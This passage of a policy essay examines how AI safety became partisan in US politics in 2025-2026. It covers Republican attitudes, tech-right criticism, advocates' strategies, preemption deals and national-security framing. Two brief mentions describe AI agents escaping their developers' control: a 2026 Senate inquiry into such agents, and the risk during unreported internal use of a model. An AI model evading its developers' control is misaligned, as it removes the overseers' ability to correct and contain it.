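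The benefit to AI safety advocates was limited to stopping a bill. Defeating new regulation takes much less discipline, since one committee chairman or one objecting senator can do it, as Cruz did with Warner's bill. Most Republicans in Congress also remain favorable to the industry. In June 2026 the news outlet NOTUS classified 118 Republicans and 134 Democrats by their public statements and bills. Nearly 70 percent of the Republicans were generally positive about AI, and less than 15 percent were critical. When the reporter asked every member to check their label, staff for a number of Democrats objected that "critical" was too simple, while the only Republican office to request a change wanted a more positive rating. The count leaves out more than half of the Republicans in Congress, who had said too little to classify, and a member can be enthusiastic about AI and still want tests for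 dangerous models. Even so, it suggests that the party is not eager to regulate AI.

The decline also left AI safety advocates with fewer experienced people to work with, though the loss was smaller than one might think. Gingrich's majority closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which employed Congress's own technology analysts, in 1995, when the older network was at its strongest. In the executive branch, Kratsios and Vought returned, and the 2025 document that offered the most to AI safety was largely the work of Ball, a free-market scholar. A year later, Ball had left and the Treasury was leading the response to Mythos.

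The shortage was worse in Congress. Askonas told Lee that traditional Republican lawmakers didn't have a strong sense of what to do about technology, and that the tech right still had to build an organization for working with them. AI safety advocates had the same problem and fewer allies. Romney, their most committed Republican senator, retired in January 2025. Obernolte came closest to being a stable partner, but many advocates opposed his June 2026 draft because it would have overridden state laws.

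The third effect was to leave more decisions to whoever could reach the president. When Lee and Ball asked how much influence the tech right would have, Askonas said it depended partly on "who has the ear of the president." Chips are the clearest case, because Trump reversed his ban on selling the H20 to China after Jensen Huang lobbied him. The phone calls of May 2026 had less effect than the canceled ceremony suggests, because Trump soon signed a similar order with a shorter review period. He may also have needed little persuading, since one source told Axios that the main reason for the delay was that the president "just hates regulation."

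Company heads gain the most from access to the president. In Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies complained that Sacks, Trump's main AI adviser, represented an industry whose interests were "fundamentally misaligned with the base." Sacks still had influence after he left the government. AI safety advocates had also relied on presidential access under Biden. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* counts Biden's 2023 executive order on AI among the results of an "inside game" that proved fragile once Trump took office.

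### How AI safety came to look like a cause of the left

Ball thought the timing mattered more than the party. He told Lee that people worried about existential risk had the most influence when ChatGPT made AI a public issue, and would probably have had as much with a Republican president. Because Biden was president, they worked with him, which gave a Republican who wanted to undo his policies a reason to distrust theirs.

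Biden's officials made this worse by using one word for several things. Ball's example was NIST's framework for managing AI risks, which discusses systemic bias at length and advises companies to consult environmental groups, among many others, about the tradeoffs in their systems. The framework is voluntary, but several state bills and laws treated it as a minimum standard. Ball wrote that this approach had turned many Republicans against AI safety, and that some wanted to close the AI Safety Institute. He didn't mention that Congress had ordered the framework in 2020, in an act with Republican sponsors, so the complaint is about how Biden's officials carried out a bipartisan instruction.

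Donors and staff added to the impression. Much of the money for AI safety work came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who have given heavily to Democrats. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and whose members lean left. Anthropic also hired former Biden officials, including Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the AI Safety Institute. When the California Democrat Scott Wiener defended Anthropic in October 2025, Sacks said this showed they were working together to impose "the Left's vision of AI regulation." Sriram Krishnan was milder, saying that AI safety organizations employed smart people doing good technical work, but that a lack of intellectual diversity tainted it. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* quotes both men.

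Leicht's "The Devil You Know" offers a less flattering explanation for the attacks. There were "no AI safety senators" in the Republican Party, he wrote, so Sacks could denounce these advocates without political consequences. If Sacks had dismissed fears about jobs or children in the same tone, powerful Republicans would have turned on him. This explains the tech right's behavior in 2025 better than a purely ideological account, because AI safety researchers are more enthusiastic about technology than most of the tech right's other opponents. Leicht's explanation held less well in 2026, when Hawley was investigating AI agents that had escaped their developers' control.

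### The advocates' reply

AI safety advocates answer that the dangers have nothing to do with party. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon doesn't depend on anyone's views about race or gender. Romney wanted to require licenses for frontier models, which Biden never proposed. A donor's voting record is also a poor guide to whether an argument is sound, and Andreessen had donated to Democrats too.

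They can also point to conservatives among them. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican campaign strategist, runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit that Woolf describes as favoring a cautious approach. Chris Stewart, the former Republican congressman who helps lead Public First, also chairs the AI team at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump.

This reply is convincing about the policies but weaker about the people. Having a few conservative leaders does not show what the rest of the staff believe, and nobody has published a reliable count. Leicht, who is sympathetic, agrees that many of these organizations were originally left of center or had shaped their message for Biden. The label may fade anyway as more security officials take an interest. In *The Flood* (July 2026), Leicht doubted that opponents could pass off national cyber director Sean Cairncross or Pentagon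 official Emil Michael as effective altruists.

### Speaking the right's language

After the 2024 election, many AI policy groups began to describe their proposals as ways to beat China or secure American leadership. They reasoned that if very powerful AI might arrive before 2029, they had to persuade Trump's officials, and that plenty of safety measures do serve national security.

In *The Real Sycophancy Problem*, Leicht argued that much of this would backfire. Political staff notice when a group that spent years asking for regulation suddenly adopts their slogans. He thought AI policy groups were especially likely to do it badly because few of their employees had worked in party politics. Some described a project as "America First" merely because it was in the United States. A group caught doing this loses its standing as a neutral expert and gains nothing in return.

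He also warned that Democrats, who were looking for a technology policy to set against Trump's, would tend to reject anything that sounded like Trump. He thought advocates would most likely fail to persuade Republicans and put off Democrats in the attempt, and that they might also lend support to policies they opposed. When the administration dropped Biden's worldwide limits on chip sales in May 2025, it used the same language about winning the AI race that safety groups had been repeating for months.

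Leicht did not object where the fit was real, as with security research or the effects of AI on workers. His argument depends on AI policy still mattering after Trump leaves office. Someone who expects AI to start rapidly improving itself by 2028 has less reason to protect a reputation with the next administration, and Leicht conceded that such a person could dismiss most of his case.

The evidence so far slightly favors him. The Action Plan included much that AI safety advocates wanted, but Ball had supported research on controlling AI before he joined the government, so the plan is weak evidence that patriotic phrasing worked. Leicht was right that Republicans might lose the midterms. After Democrats take over the committees in January, it should become clearer whether they will hold a grudge against groups that courted Trump.

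### Joining the populists or making a deal

The alliance with populists and religious conservatives has produced the most visible success, the defeat of the moratorium. Ball and Leicht nonetheless proposed in the fall of 2025 that AI safety advocates leave the alliance. Under their proposal, Congress would regulate frontier models and, in return, override a broad range of state AI laws. Leicht thought concerns about jobs and children would soon crowd out catastrophic risk as a political issue, so advocates should make a deal while they still had something to offer.

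"The Devil You Know" argued that driving out the tech right would probably put less knowledgeable people in charge. It also argued that populist senators found it easy to introduce strict bills because they did not have to govern, and that they might lose interest in frontier safety once they were governing. A Republican Party divided over AI also gave outsiders more room to maneuver than a united one would.

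Shakeel Hashim of Transformer, a publication whose main funder was Open Philanthropy, called the deal "a terrible idea." He argued that supporters of preemption, who had failed to find even 50 votes in the Senate, would now need 60, and that every exception added to win over a Democrat would lose Republican votes. Advocates who abandoned their allies, he said, would also confirm the accusation that they were secretly working with the industry, and would have nobody to help them in the next fight. He suggested a narrower trade, in which Congress would set federal rules on frontier safety and override only the state laws on that subject.

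Hashim's forecast has been more accurate, since the FRONTIER Act of July 2026 is close to the trade he described. Each of Lori Trahan's proposals between June and November also made the preemption terms more favorable to advocates, which supports the groups that thought waiting would help them. But none of these proposals has become law, and the later ones offer less to the Republicans whose votes they need.

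Leicht's better argument is that the alliance limits what its members can accept. In *The Flood*, he describes how Americans for Responsible Innovation answered the June draft with advertisements against Trahan. The advertisements left out the draft's safety rules, connected preemption with murders and school shootings, and in one case ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. A legislator who saw this might hesitate to propose any compromise on frontier AI. The groups could reply that the override was a serious flaw and that pressure helped get it narrowed. But Leicht argues that they couldn't have accepted even a good bargain, because child safety groups and unions would never trade away state laws for rules on catastrophic risk alone.

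### Working through national security

Askonas made the case for this approach in 2024, arguing that proposals to pause AI or restrict models above a computing threshold would fail unless their supporters could connect them to the threat from China, because the argument from national security was much stronger. He has mostly been right so far. Congress has passed no computing threshold, while the administration set up a review of hacking ability and the House put chip controls in a defense bill. By September 2026 even a free-market think tank was discussing a slowdown on these terms. The American Enterprise Institute's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* argues that a country considering pacing frontier AI must also "get serious about ensuring reciprocal Chinese restraint." American and Chinese leaders had discussed AI safety in Beijing that May, according to the Center for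 AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*.

National security arguments have been more effective with this administration than any others, but the results are narrow. Officials who think about attacks will look for models that help attackers, and the June order covers only those models. Dave Kasten, a policy specialist quoted in Transformer, considered the order's 30-day review a "reasonable compromise" but asked what the government would learn about models that companies use only internally. Anthropic had been using Mythos for about a month before the government knew of it, and a model could escape its developer's control during such a period.

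Secrecy is another drawback, as the unpublished testing framework showed. The argument about China can also support the opposite policy, because an official who believes the United States must stay ahead may conclude that a risky model should be released sooner.

### Sponsors from both parties

Some advocates think it was a mistake to seek Biden's executive order when only one party supported it, because the order made legislators feel bypassed and was easy to revoke. In their view, AI safety groups should endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties, and have them ready for when a crisis makes Congress want to act. Others defend the order, saying that it drew attention to safety testing and that a company that has to report bad results has a reason to improve them.

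A bill almost always needs a sponsor from each party to pass, but bipartisan sponsorship does not guarantee a vote. Bipartisan bills have a good record on narrow subjects. The Take It Down Act, on intimate images shared without consent, passed the House 409 to 2. Passing bipartisan bills on frontier safety has been harder. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, told NOTUS that bipartisan work on AI had "ground to a halt" and that Trump's hands-off approach had "really set things back in Congress." In September 2026, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, sought unanimous consent for an AI "kill switch" that companies would control. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that he thought anything more would be impossible before the midterms and probably in the lame-duck session too.

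Campaign donors are trying a version of the same strategy. Public First has separate super PACs for Republicans and Democrats, according to Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*. Leicht wants to go further, with independent organizations that each know one political camp well. He argues that a Republican presidential candidate might listen to a donor who cares about AI safety, but not to one with roots in the Democratic establishment. Many small groups would also be harder to attack than one prominent network, but they might ask for different things. Advocates already disagree about whether to persuade developers to stop or to help the most responsible ones stay ahead, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*.

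Winning the midterms gives Democrats a reason to claim AI safety as their issue. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (December 1, 2026), Trahan, who wrote both of the main House drafts with a Republican, argued that voters had backed AI guardrails and that her party should not wait until 2028 to deliver them. The same series included an article addressed to Republicans, "Republicans can help America win the AI race safely."
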